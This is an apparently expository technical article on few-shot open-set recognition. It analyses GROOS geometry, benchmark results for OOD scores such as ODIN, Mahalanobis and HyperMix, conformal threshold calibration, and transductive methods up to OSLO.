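Three propositions in the paper describe the geometry. In one, the boundaries halfway between each pair of points divide the feature space into cells, and every example in a cell has the same order of points from nearest to farthest. Five prototypes and a generic point allow up to 720 such orders. The paper calls a cell viable for class $i$ only if the prototype of class $i$ is nearest and the generic point is second nearest. Across all five classes, 120 of the 720 orders are viable, whereas an ordinary Prototypical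 Network can use every cell.

The next proposition concerns classes that have no viable cell. This can happen when there is a generic point, but not in an ordinary Prototypical Network with distinct prototypes, because the points right around a prototype are always nearest to it. In the paper's example, the generic point is at (1, 0) and two prototypes are at (0, 0) and (−1, 0). An input from the class with its prototype at (−1, 0) would have to be to the left of −0.5 to be nearest to its own prototype, and to the right of 0.5 to be nearer to the generic point than to the other prototype. No input can meet both conditions, so training could not fix this without moving the points.

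The last proposition explains a pattern that Kvinge and colleagues saw when they plotted the features in two dimensions. An encoder trained with a generic point arranged the classes around it like petals, while training with Background Detection seemed only to tighten the clusters. They prove that if every class has a viable region, each of those regions touches the central region of points nearer to $g$ than to any prototype. On a straight line from a viable point of class $i$ to $g$, every point is nearer to $g$ than to the prototype of any other class. At some point $g$ also becomes nearer than $c_i$, and there the line passes directly from the region of class $i$ into the central one.

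In another of the paper's examples, $g$ is at the origin of a plane and four prototypes are one unit away, up, down, left and right. The viable region of the right-hand class is a strip of width 1 that begins halfway to its prototype and continues outwards forever. This is the two-dimensional version of the −20 problem. With $g$ at the origin, a query is nearer to $c_k$ than to $g$ exactly when

$$f(x)\cdot c_k > \tfrac12 \lVert c_k\rVert^2$$

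that is, when its features reach more than halfway to the prototype in that direction. There is no upper limit, so GROOS rejects a foreign input only if its features happen not to point strongly towards a known class.

### Why prototypes must be more than 60 degrees apart

The inequalities have a further consequence that the paper does not draw. Suppose they hold for every example of classes $i$ and $j$. Each inequality confines the features to one side of a flat boundary, so the points that satisfy all of them form a convex region, and the average of any points in a convex region is also in it. The prototype $c_i$ is such an average. It must therefore satisfy the inequalities itself, and putting $f(x) = c_i$ gives

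$$\lVert c_i - g\rVert < \lVert c_i - c_j\rVert$$

The same argument for class $j$ gives $\lVert c_j - g\rVert < \lVert c_i - c_j\rVert$. In the triangle formed by $g$ and the two prototypes, the side between the prototypes is thus longer than either of the others, so the angle opposite it, at $g$, is the largest. Since the three angles add up to 180 degrees, any two prototypes must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the generic point $g$.

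This condition is stricter than requiring a viable region to exist. Two prototypes that are each one unit from $g$ and 50 degrees apart both have viable regions, but each lies outside its own. If all of a class's examples fell in its region, their average, which is the prototype, would be there too. So each class must have some examples outside its region.

The rule limits how many classes fit around one generic point. On a line, only two fit, one on each side, which is why four species were too many. In a plane, at most five fit, because six would need more than 360 degrees. In three dimensions, at most twelve fit, at the corners of an icosahedron, where neighbours are about 63 degrees apart as seen from the centre.

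In high dimensions the limit stops mattering. ResNet18, the medium-sized image network that Kvinge and colleagues use as an encoder, produces 512 features. Placing one class in each direction along every axis gives 1,024 classes at least 90 degrees apart. At angles a little above 60 degrees, at least $10^{27}$ classes would fit, because each prototype rules out only the directions within 60 degrees of it, and in 512 dimensions those are less than one part in $10^{27}$ of all directions.

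The encoder still has to spread the classes out, which it learns to do for its training data but may not do for other data. The angles suggest why a centred generic point could help. Suppose an encoder places all the classes of a new dataset in one cluster, centred 10 units from the origin. Each class is 3 units from the cluster's centre, in a direction at right angles to the others and to the line from the origin. Any two classes are then 90 degrees apart when measured from the cluster's centre, but only about 23 degrees apart when measured from the origin, which is far too close for GROOS. Kvinge and colleagues justify Centered GROOS less geometrically, arguing that an encoder that has never trained on similar data cannot have learned to arrange it around the origin.

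### Results on familiar data

The first experiments used three datasets: CIFAR100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Omniglot (handwritten characters). Kvinge and colleagues split the classes of each dataset between training and testing, as in miniImageNet. They gave each method four days of training on one graphics processor, enough for 250,000 to 500,000 episodes. Performance levelled off near 250,000 episodes.

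They then tested each model on 1,000 episodes, each with five known classes and five labelled examples per class. Every episode had 80 queries, eight from each known class and 40 from classes outside the support set. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, with the variation between training runs where the paper reports it. The last two columns are for a much smaller encoder with four convolutional layers, which was common in earlier few-shot research.

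| Method | CIFAR100, ResNet18 | CUB-200, ResNet18 | Omniglot, ResNet18 | CIFAR100, small encoder | CUB-200, small encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinDist | 88.6 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 0.2 | 99.5 ± 0.1 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| LCBO | 84.7 ± 0.4 | 87.6 ± 0.3 | 99.3 ± 0.1 | **75.9** | **72.0** |
| Background Detection | 86.9 ± 0.3 | 88.0 ± 0.7 | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 66.0 | 60.4 |
| GROOS | **90.2 ± 0.3** | **90.6 ± 0.7** | 99.5 ± 0.1 | 75.0 | 66.6 |
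| Centered GROOS | 88.4 ± 0.8 | 89.5 ± 0.1 | 99.5 ± 0.1 | 71.4 | 65.4 |

With ResNet18, GROOS scores highest on the photograph and bird datasets. On CIFAR100 it beats MinDist by 1.6 points. That gap is larger than the variation between runs, so it is probably real, but it is a modest improvement for a method that needs an extra layer and a new training scheme. All five methods score close to 100 on Omniglot, so that dataset doesn't show which is better.

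The choice of encoder matters much more than the choice of score. Replacing ResNet18 with the small network lowers MinDist's result on the birds by 22 points, whereas the best and worst methods with ResNet18 are only 3 points apart. The ranking of the methods also changes, as LCBO comes last with ResNet18 on both photographs and birds but first with the small encoder. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that learned boundaries may suit simpler features or lower-dimensional feature spaces.

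However, ResNet18 had already been trained to classify ImageNet, a very large collection of everyday photographs, while the small network probably started from random weights, since it has no standard pretrained version. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from the network's smaller size and how much from its lack of pretraining.

### Results on unfamiliar data

A biologist with a few labelled slides usually has no large collection of similar slides to train on. To imitate this, Kvinge and colleagues trained every method on some ImageNet classes and tested it, without further training, on the rest and on five other datasets, including Aircraft (photographs of aircraft models), Textures (surfaces such as fabrics and patterns) and Fruits. The results are again AUROC figures with ResNet18.

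| Test data | MinDist | LCBO | Background Detection | GROOS | Centered GROOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.0 ± 0.1 | 92.6 ± 0.1 | 93.6 ± 0.1 | **95.7 ± 0.1** | 95.0 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR100 | 80.1 ± 0.6 | 76.3 ± 1.0 | 77.5 ± 0.9 | 74.3 ± 3.0 | **80.6 ± 0.8** |
| Omniglot | **85.5 ± 0.7** | 68.5 ± 1.6 | 58.6 ± 1.9 | 74.6 ± 1.4 | 82.1 ± 0.5 |
| Aircraft | 59.4 ± 0.3 | 54.7 ± 0.5 | 58.4 ± 0.4 | 53.8 ± 0.3 | **61.8 ± 4.7** |
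| Textures | 72.7 ± 0.8 | 65.3 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 1.0 | **82.3 ± 0.2** |
| Fruits | 95.3 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 2.2 | 89.8 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | **96.2 ± 0.3** |

The scores in the ImageNet row are inflated for every method. The standard pretrained weights come from training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the encoder had probably already been trained on the test classes, with their labels, before the experiment began.

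GROOS loses its lead when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Its AUROC on CIFAR100 is 90.2 after training on other CIFAR100 classes but 74.3 after training on ImageNet, and on Omniglot it falls from 99.5 to 74.6. These drops would be expected if an encoder spreads classes around the origin only for the kind of data it was trained on. Moving the generic point to the centre of the episode recovers 6 to 8 points on CIFAR100, Omniglot, Aircraft and Textures, and 5 on Fruits.

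Centered GROOS has the highest average on four of the five new datasets, but on two of them its lead is smaller than the variation between runs. It leads MinDist by half a point on CIFAR100, and it leads by 2.4 points on Aircraft, where its own runs vary by 4.7. Its lead on Fruits is small but larger than the variation. The lead is large only on Textures, where Centered GROOS scores 82.3, compared with 75.2 for GROOS and 72.7 for MinDist.

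MinDist scores highest on Omniglot, by more than 3 points. Kvinge and colleagues conjecture that Centered GROOS suits data moderately different from the training set, and that plain distance is safer when the data is very different, as handwritten characters are from photographs. The Omniglot result is the only evidence that plain distance is safer in such cases.

The Aircraft results are poor for every method. If the scores of known and unknown queries follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 61.8 means that a threshold accepting 90% of known queries would also accept about 80% of unknown ones. In a test episode, the classifier would accept 36 known aircraft and 32 unknown ones. With the same assumption and 90% acceptance of known queries, the best Textures result corresponds to accepting about 49% of unknown queries, and the best CIFAR100 result from the first experiment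 to about 29%.

Aircraft photographs look much more like ImageNet than Omniglot's handwritten characters do, yet the best score on Omniglot is more than 20 points higher. A dataset's similarity to ImageNet therefore doesn't predict how well a detector will separate the dataset's known classes from its unknown ones. A likely explanation is the one Li and colleagues gave for their dogs and cats. Nothing in ImageNet training requires an encoder to tell similar models of airliner apart, so their features overlap. Handwritten characters may be unlike the encoder's training images, but a distance can still separate them as long as different characters produce different features.

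A bigger encoder doesn't solve the problem either. With ResNet50, a deeper network of the same family, Centered GROOS improves from 80.6 to 84.2 on CIFAR100 and from 82.3 to 84.2 on Textures, but falls from 61.8 to 59.1 on Aircraft. LCBO's advantage with the small encoder mostly disappears on new datasets. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that learned boundaries don't transfer well to different kinds of data.

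The table's result for Background Detection on Omniglot may be partly a rounding error. The paper also reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of the queries that a detector flags are really unknown. AUROC and AUPR agree within about four points for most entries, but here they are 58.6 and 76.6. If a query's distance to every prototype exceeds the constant $M$ by some 19 units, single-precision arithmetic rounds its score to exactly 1, and all such queries tie. A complete tie gives an AUROC of 50. When half the queries are unknown, it also gives an AUPR of 75 in software that joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines. Both reported figures are close to these values. If rounding is the cause, ranking the queries by the logarithm of the sum in the denominator would avoid the ties and might give a better result.

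### What the experiment leaves open

Kvinge and colleagues say that all existing methods struggle on data unlike the training set, and that this is a major obstacle to using them in many sciences. Encoders have improved a great deal since 2021, so these scores do not show how well a current system would perform. The comparison between methods may not hold either, because it changed so much between the small encoder and ResNet18.

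The experiment also has no OOD queries in the sense of the dog collection. In the transfer tests, the whole episode is foreign to the encoder, but the known and unknown queries always come from the same dataset. The experiment therefore tests how well five scores find unknown classes, but not whether they would catch a foreign input. The geometry gives reason to doubt that GROOS would. None of the five methods is a standard OOD detector such as ODIN, which the paper discusses, so the claim that OOD methods are unsuitable rests mainly on the earlier result of Wang's group. With ResNet18, MinDist, an ordinary distance score, stays within 2 points of the best method on seven of the nine combinations of training and test data, all except Aircraft and Textures.

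Neither measure helps a user choose a threshold, and the support set contains no unknown examples to choose it with. Some later methods avoid a hand-picked threshold by giving the classifier an extra prototype for unknown inputs, which closely resembles the generic point and may derive from it. *Task Adaptive Negative Envision for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (2022) generates such prototypes from each episode's support examples, and *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* tests rejecting a query when a "garbage" prototype gets the highest probability.

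Half the queries in every test episode were unknown, a larger share than many users would see. AUPR depends on this share. Boudiaf and colleagues note that random guessing has an AUPR equal to it, so the baseline was 50 in this experiment and would be 5 if one query in twenty were unknown. The AUROC of MinDist, LCBO, Background Detection and GROOS would on average stay the same, because these methods score each query separately.

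Centered GROOS differs because the other queries help determine the generic point. In the test episodes, this point was the average of 25 support examples and 80 queries, and 40 of those 105 images were unknown. With few unknown queries, or with only one query at a time, the generic point moves to the middle of the known classes. On the line, with classes −6 and −2 known, it would move to about −4. A lone specimen reading 2 would then be 6 from the generic point but only 4 from class −2, so the classifier would accept it.

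The damage could be much smaller in a high-dimensional feature space. Suppose five known classes and one unknown class are all one unit from the origin and at right angles to each other. A typical unknown query is then about 1.10 units from the average of the known prototypes and 1.41 units from each of them, so the classifier still rejects it.

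## Standard shift detectors tested with five or ten examples per class

The 2021 experiment included no standard OOD detector, so it couldn't show whether such detectors fail with only a few examples per class. Mehta and colleagues tested several detectors that work well with thousands of examples per class, but gave them only five or ten. They compared these detectors with their own method, HyperMix.

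The test episodes come from the 20 test classes of CIFAR-FS and the 20 of miniImageNet. Each episode has five known classes and 20 queries, ten from the known classes and ten from the other fifteen. The ten unknown queries are OOS, though the paper calls them "near-OOD". The results are averages over 400 episodes. As in the 2021 experiment, no query comes from a different dataset, so the results don't show whether the detectors still detect that kind of shift.

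The encoder, ResNet-12, produces 640 features. On top of it sits a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. This hypernetwork $H$ turns the features of each support example into a vector of weights, and the average over the $K$ examples of class $n$ gives that class's weights:

$$w_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in S_n} H(f(x_i))$$

A linear classifier with these weights then labels the queries. The design resembles a Prototypical Network that averages weights instead of features.

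### Scores borrowed from OOD detection

The simplest score is maximum softmax, the classifier's highest class probability. Entropy uses the same probabilities but measures how evenly they are spread across the classes.

ODIN modifies maximum softmax in two ways. It divides the class scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it nudges every pixel of the query by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the highest probability:

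$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \log \max_k P(y=k \mid x;\, T)\Big)$$

The nudge should help known inputs more than unknown ones, which would widen the gap between their scores.

Deep Mahalanobis measures distance to the nearest class but takes account of how the classes vary:

$$d_k^2 = (f(x)-c_k)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-c_k)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together within classes. If pictures of the same class differ a lot in brightness but little in shape, a difference in shape is weighted more heavily than a difference in brightness. The method repeats this calculation with features from several layers of the encoder.

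The last score, pNML (predictive normalized maximum likelihood), is computed by refitting the last layer once for each possible label, with the query included as an example of that label. Each refitted layer gives a probability to the label assigned to the query, and the score is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. Only one label should get a high probability if the query is similar to the labelled examples, but the layer may be able to fit any label to an unfamiliar query, which raises the score.

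The table gives AUROC on the hypernetwork, multiplied by 100, and in the last column the FPR@90 with five examples on CIFAR-FS.

| Score | CIFAR-FS, 5 examples | CIFAR-FS, 10 examples | miniImageNet, 5 examples | miniImageNet, 10 examples | FPR@90 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 78.4 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 57.7 |
| Entropy | 69.7 | 71.9 | 62.7 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| ODIN | 78.7 | 81.8 | 72.9 | 75.5 | 56.4 |
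| Deep Mahalanobis | 63.7 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 63.6 | 80.1 |
| pNML | 60.4 | 66.4 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 78.5 |

The two most elaborate scores do worst on CIFAR-FS. At the threshold that accepts 90% of known queries, the Mahalanobis score accepts 80% of unknown ones, compared with 90% if one query in ten were rejected at random. Maximum softmax does much better than in the four-species example, probably because with 640 features an unknown class can lie off to one side of all five known classes, where none of them gets a high probability.

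ODIN nearly ties with maximum softmax because its tuned settings make the two methods almost the same. With five examples per class on CIFAR-FS, the settings that worked best on the validation classes were a temperature of 1, which has no effect, and the smallest of the three input perturbations tried. The entropy results are harder to explain, since entropy usually ranks queries much as maximum softmax does. Entropy's ten-example results are also identical on the two datasets, to the second decimal and including the error margin, so at least one is probably a copying mistake.

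### Why five examples cannot fill a covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for 640 features has 640 × 641 / 2 = 205,120 distinct entries, which for the Mahalanobis detector must be estimated from 25 images. Five examples vary in at most four directions around their average, so five classes give at most 20 directions in total. The estimated variance in the other 620 is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and $d_k^2$ can't be computed.

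One common repair is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variance. If an unknown class differs from the nearest known class in a random direction, the pseudo-inverse retains on average only 20/640, or about 3%, of the squared difference. Another repair adds a small constant to every variance. This gives the 620 directions without variance equal and very large weights, so the result is close to plain distance, which needs no covariance matrix.

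Mehta and colleagues compared the singular values of covariance matrices estimated from few and from many examples, and found the few-shot matrix degenerate. Using earlier layers doesn't help much, since even the encoder's first block has 64 features. Ten examples per class raise the number of usable directions to 45, still fewer than 64, and the Mahalanobis detector gains about 4 points on CIFAR-FS.

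The same shortage of examples affects pNML. Almost every query has some component that none of the 25 examples share, and the last layer can use it to fit any label the method tries, so known and unknown queries both look unusual.

### Practice with classes left out of the episode

Developers can't train on the user's unknown classes, but they can imitate the situation. A training episode uses only a few of the 64 training classes, so the rest can serve as practice unknowns. Liu and colleagues built their 2020 method PEELER on this idea. Each of its training episodes draws ten classes, five known and five left out, and minimises

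$$-\sum_{\text{known}} \log P(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{left out}} \sum_{k} P(k \mid x) \log P(k \mid x)$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second is lowest when a left-out query gets the same probability for every class, which makes the query easy to reject using its maximum softmax probability.

PEELER also addresses the covariance problem. A second network, trained on thousands of earlier episodes, predicts how much weight each feature should get for a class, but ignores how features vary together. With five examples per class on miniImageNet, a Prototypical Network had an AUROC of 66.0. Adding only the predicted weights raised it to 66.5, a gain within the error margin. The new loss alone raised it to 67.9, and both together raised it to 69.9.

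In the same year, Jeong and Kim proposed OOD-MAML, which splits a five-class episode into five yes-or-no tasks, one per class. A network trained only on five examples of one class would learn to accept everything, so the method adds a few fake images as negative examples and learns their pixels during training. For a new class, it adjusts the network to separate the real images from the fakes. It then alters the fakes so that the adjusted network classifies them as members of the class, and adjusts the network again with both the original and altered fakes. This puts negative examples close to the class and tightens the boundary. Real images from left-out classes are used only afterwards, to test how well the adjusted network rejects them.

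On miniImageNet, OOD-MAML rejected more unknown queries than ODIN and Mahalanobis, but it also rejected more known ones. With a threshold intended to accept 95% of known queries, it rejected 67.7% of unknown queries, while ODIN and Mahalanobis rejected only 12% to 18%. Half the queries were known and OOD-MAML's overall detection accuracy was 62.1%, so it must have accepted only 2 × 62.1 − 67.7 ≈ 56% of known queries. The same calculation gives 88% to 92% for the other detectors. Jeong and Kim had chosen OOD-MAML's threshold on training classes, and it evidently didn't suit the miniImageNet test classes. On the easier Omniglot characters, the threshold did accept 95% of known queries. OOD-MAML still had the best overall accuracy on miniImageNet, but its lead over the best version of ODIN was only 62% to 55%.

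HyperMix combines practice unknowns with Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions. One of its two steps, ParamMix, blends pairs of support images. The hypernetwork generates weights for each blend, and these count towards both classes in proportion to the blended label. The other step, OOE-Mix, blends a known query with an image from a left-out class. The left-out image is labelled with equal probability for every known class. With five classes and a blend that is 70% known, the target probability is 0.76 for the correct class and 0.06 for each of the others. At test time HyperMix uses ordinary maximum softmax.

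| Training of the hypernetwork | CIFAR-FS, 5 examples | CIFAR-FS, 10 examples | miniImageNet, 5 examples | miniImageNet, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 78.4 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| With unmixed practice unknowns | 81.7 | 83.1 | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| ParamMix only | 79.2 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 75.5 |
| OOE-Mix only | 81.1 | **84.1** | 74.8 | 76.7 |
| HyperMix (both) | **82.4** | 83.2 | **75.0** | **77.5** |

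With five examples per class on CIFAR-FS, the practice unknowns add more than 3 points without any mixing, and HyperMix adds less than one more. Five more examples per class would have helped about as much as the practice unknowns. Mixing matters more on miniImageNet, where unmixed practice unknowns help little with five examples per class and not at all with ten. The benefit also depends on the classifier, since unmixed practice unknowns lowered the AUROC of a Prototypical Network on CIFAR-FS from 75.4 to 73.1.

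Mehta and colleagues suggest that the two steps protect against different unknowns, and they tested this on artificial unknowns. On blends of a known and a left-out class, HyperMix had an AUROC of 83.4, level with OOE-Mix. On blends of two known classes, its AUROC was 62.0, below the 65.9 of ParamMix alone, so it doesn't fully combine the strengths of OOE-Mix and ParamMix. Wrong labels in the support set do more damage. When images from unknown classes replaced 40% of the support examples, HyperMix's AUROC on CIFAR-FS fell to 66.4.

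### What the error rates mean for a user

Let $\pi$ be the share of unknown queries and $F$ the FPR@90. Among the queries that the classifier accepts, the share that belong to no known class is

$$\frac{\pi F}{\pi F + 0.9\,(1-\pi)}$$

HyperMix has an $F$ of 53.7% on CIFAR-FS, so if half the queries are unknown, about 37% of the queries it accepts are unknown, as in the earlier example of FPR@90. Maximum softmax with no practice unknowns would give 39%, so HyperMix's 4-point gain in AUROC makes little difference to the user.

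If only one query in twenty is unknown, the share falls to about 3%, but it would be only 5% with no detector. The rejected queries are also less useful in this case, because the classifier wrongly rejects 9.5% of all queries as unknown and correctly rejects only 2.3%. A biologist who searched the rejected specimens for new species would find that four in five belonged to species already in the support set.

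Accepted known queries can also get the wrong label. HyperMix labels 81% of known queries correctly when it has to label them all. When half the stream is unknown, between 50% and 57% of the queries it accepts get the right label. The figure is 57% if it would have mislabelled every known query it rejects, and 50% if it would have labelled them all correctly.

### Setting a threshold with five examples

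Researchers can find the threshold that accepts 90% of known queries because they know the test labels. A user has to set it from the support examples. Conformal anomaly detection does this by comparing the query with $n$ calibration examples, which are known inputs that played no part in building the score. If $a$ is a score that is higher for stranger inputs, the query's p-value, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it, is

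$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : a(x_i) \ge a(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The user rejects the query if $p(x) \le \alpha$. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that a known query differs from the calibration examples only by chance. Each of the $n+1$ scores is then equally likely to be the highest, and the probability of rejecting a known query is at most $\alpha$.

With $n$ calibration examples, a query's p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. For five examples the minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17, so a rule with $\alpha = 0.05$ would never reject a query, even a handwritten digit among dog photographs. The minimum falls to about 0.09 with ten examples and reaches 0.05 only with nineteen. Pooling all 25 examples of a 5-way 5-shot episode lowers it to about 0.04, but the guarantee on false alarms then holds only on average over the known classes, so a class that varies more than the others could get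 most of them.

Few-shot classifiers also need the calibration examples to compute their prototypes. Suppose the features of a class have total variance $v$. The expected squared distance from a support example to the average of all five support examples is $0.8v$. For a new query of the same class it is $1.2v$, which is 50% more, so calibrating on the support examples' distances would cause far too many false alarms. One remedy, from *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), is to leave out each example in turn when computing its score. Comparing each example with the average of the other four gives $1.25v$, which is close to $1.2v$ but not equal, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

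In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) tested leave-one-out calibration on photographs of manufactured goods. With four normal images per product, the lowest false-alarm rate they could target was 20%. When they added noise to the test images of MVTec, a standard inspection dataset, the actual rate was 34%. Adding noise to photographs of flawless products creates a covariate shift, which violates exchangeability. On a second dataset, VisA, the false-alarm rate stayed below the target.

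Thai and Nguyen also considered borrowing a threshold from other product categories. Without further assumptions about the data, a user who sees no false alarms in $n$ randomly chosen categories can be 95% confident that the threshold's false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$. This takes 14 categories for a rate of 20% and 59 for 5%. Thai and Nguyen had three or four categories available for the check, and none of their 960 configurations produced a usable threshold.

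Even nineteen proper calibration examples guarantee the 5% rate only on average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$ if scores are continuous, so about one user in seven would have a rate that high. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) reports that when users test many inputs at once, ordinary conformal p-values control the share of false alarms for a particular calibration set only if that set is very large.

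None of these guarantees limits how many unknown inputs the classifier accepts. A detector that scored inputs at random would meet the 5% guarantee and accept 95% of unknown queries. Even a good detector can miss most unknown inputs if they are rare and the user wants few false alarms. *Beyond Validity* (2026) simulates batches of 1,000 queries in which 1% are unknown, using a standard procedure that aims to keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms. At an AUROC of 0.99, the procedure found 10% of the unknown queries on average, and 87% of the time it found none. To flag ten queries in such a batch, it needs p-values of 0.001 or less, which require at least 999 calibration examples.

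### Results from 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved considerably on miniImageNet since HyperMix, but much less on CIFAR-FS. In *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) place features in hyperbolic space, which has more room towards its edge than ordinary space and suits tree-like data. Their method estimates how each known class varies, combines these estimates to create artificial unknown classes, and trains on both the known and artificial classes. It pushes the artificial classes towards the centre and the known ones towards the edge, a layout similar to that of GROOS.

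With five examples per class, the method reached an AUROC of 84.6 on miniImageNet, compared with 60.4 for a Prototypical Network, 67.4 for PEELER and 82.3 for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-FS, the method scored 83.0, only 0.1 above FEAT, a 2020 few-shot classifier with no training for unknown classes. HyperMix scored a similar 82.4 on CIFAR-FS, but on different episodes. Yu and colleagues use 75 known and 75 unknown queries, with the unknown ones from five classes. They label the 75 strangest queries as unknown, but a user wouldn't know how many to reject.

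*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, from March 2026, extends the tests to video, comparing rejection methods on five datasets of human actions. The best method, FR-Disc, subtracts the nearest known class's features from the query's and passes the difference to a small network trained on practice examples of unknown actions to decide when to reject. The table shows AUROC with five examples per class for SAFSAR, the stronger of the two video classifiers tested. The entropy loss is similar to PEELER's, and the garbage prototype is an extra class for unknown queries.

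| Dataset | No special training | Entropy loss | Garbage prototype | FR-Disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 75.8 | **76.6** |
| SSv2 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 77.6 | **81.6** |
| NTURGBD | 91.4 | 91.9 | 89.4 | **94.3** |
| HMDB51 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 76.5 | **87.9** |
| UCF101 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 81.9 | **98.9** |

The garbage prototype loses 16 points on UCF101. According to the benchmark paper, this is because it memorises the unknown actions used in training instead of learning a general idea of an unknown action.

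STRM, the other video classifier, also had a badly placed threshold. Without special training, it ranked queries well, with an AUROC of 86.8 on UCF101. But with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and half the queries unknown, it correctly accepted or rejected only 51% of them.

In the benchmark, a classifier also detects unknown actions better on datasets where it labels known ones more accurately, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.99. With only five datasets, this may mostly show that some are easier than others. Results within one dataset give less support to the idea that a better classifier is enough to detect unknown classes. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the new method's accuracy on miniImageNet is only 3 points above that of a Prototypical Network, but its AUROC is 24 points higher. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of known classes from five to ten, with one example each,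 their basic model's accuracy fell from 56% to 40% while its AUROC rose from 59 to 71.

Better encoders can help without any few-shot training. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) tested general-purpose encoders on photographs of 306 small bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, Poland, with a median of four photographs per statue. Each statue is a class, and a query is OOS when the collection has no other photographs of its statue. The table shows the percentage of unknown statues accepted when 90% of known statues are accepted. The two scores are the similarity to the best-matching statue and the margin between the best and second-best matches.

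| Encoder | Similarity | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.4 | 59.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8 | 27.7 |
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 19.6 |
| DINOv3 | 21.6 | **7.7** |

The margin's success is surprising because, like softmax, it ignores how close the best match is. It probably works here because there are many known classes. An unknown dwarf will often resemble several of the 306 statues about equally, whereas with only two or five known classes, there may be just one that is remotely similar.

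These results may be better than a tourist with a phone would get. Two photographers took 67% of the pictures, and a known query can match another picture by the same person, perhaps from the same visit. When Kargın removed all other pictures by the query's photographer, DINOv2 identified 82% of known statues, compared with 93% in the standard test. The rejection test doesn't include this change. The near-known unknowns that Chen and colleagues describe are another reason not to rely on the encoder alone. Their method decides whether there is enough evidence for the class that the classifier predicts, and it needs no unknown examples for tuning. It reduced mistakes on such unknowns in tests with birds, aircraft and hard ImageNet classes.

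## Sorting a whole batch when part of it belongs to no known class

Most of the detectors so far judge each query alone, although Centered GROOS also uses the other queries in the episode. A laboratory sorting an archive of 150 images has them all at once, and even the unlabelled images contain information about the classes. In the four-species example, estimating a species' centre from five labelled specimens gives a standard error of 0.45. Adding fifteen more specimens of the same species would reduce it to 0.22, even if no expert had labelled them.

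A transductive few-shot classifier may use the whole unlabelled query set when it predicts labels, whereas an inductive classifier handles each query separately, according to *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026). Transductive methods usually assume that every query belongs to a known class, and often that the classes are equally common. For example, *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) defines the query set as samples spread uniformly over the known classes.

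### How unknown specimens drag a prototype

Suppose the batch contains 15 specimens of each of the four species on the line, and the user has labelled five specimens each of class −6 and class −2. A simple transductive method gives each query the label of the nearest prototype, then recomputes each prototype as the average of its support examples and the queries it has just received. Nearly all the specimens of species 2 and 6 go to class −2, because it is the nearer of the two options. Ignoring the few readings that cross the boundary at −4, the new prototype of class −2 is

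$$\frac{5(-2)+15(-2)+15(2)+15(6)}{50} = 1.6$$

The boundary between the two known classes moves from −4 to −2.2, so 42% of class −2 specimens now get the label −6. After further rounds, the prototypes settle near −4.5 and 3.0, and about 90% of class −2 specimens get the wrong label. Before the updates, the distance rule with a threshold of 2 accepted 98% of known specimens and 1% of unknown ones. Afterwards it accepts half of each.

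Forcing the classes to be equal in size does the same damage faster. *SPECTRA* (2026), a method for classifying audio, shares the queries among the known classes under balanced constraints and then averages them into the prototypes. On the line, with squared distances and no smoothing of the shares, an equal split assigns the 30 lowest readings to class −6 and the 30 highest to class −2. After a single round, nearly all the known specimens have one label and nearly all the unknown ones have the other.

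One precaution is to update the prototypes only with confident predictions, as *Closing the Estimation Gap* (2026) does for videos from unfamiliar sources. This helps when wrong labels have low confidence. It wouldn't help on the line, because softmax confidence is highest for the unknown species.

### OSLO gives every query a weight

Boudiaf and colleagues designed OSLO (Open-Set Likelihood Optimization) to learn from the batch without trusting all of it. The method leaves the encoder unchanged and treats each known class as a round Gaussian cluster in feature space, with all classes equally common:

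$$p(x,k) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2\big)$$

An ordinary transductive likelihood sums $\log p(x_i,k)$ over all support examples and queries, with each $z_{ik}$ giving the share of example $i$ assigned to class $k$. The shares of an example add up to one, so every query has to fit somewhere and a distant one pulls hard on a prototype. OSLO multiplies each example's term by a latent score $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1, which the method has to work out along with everything else:

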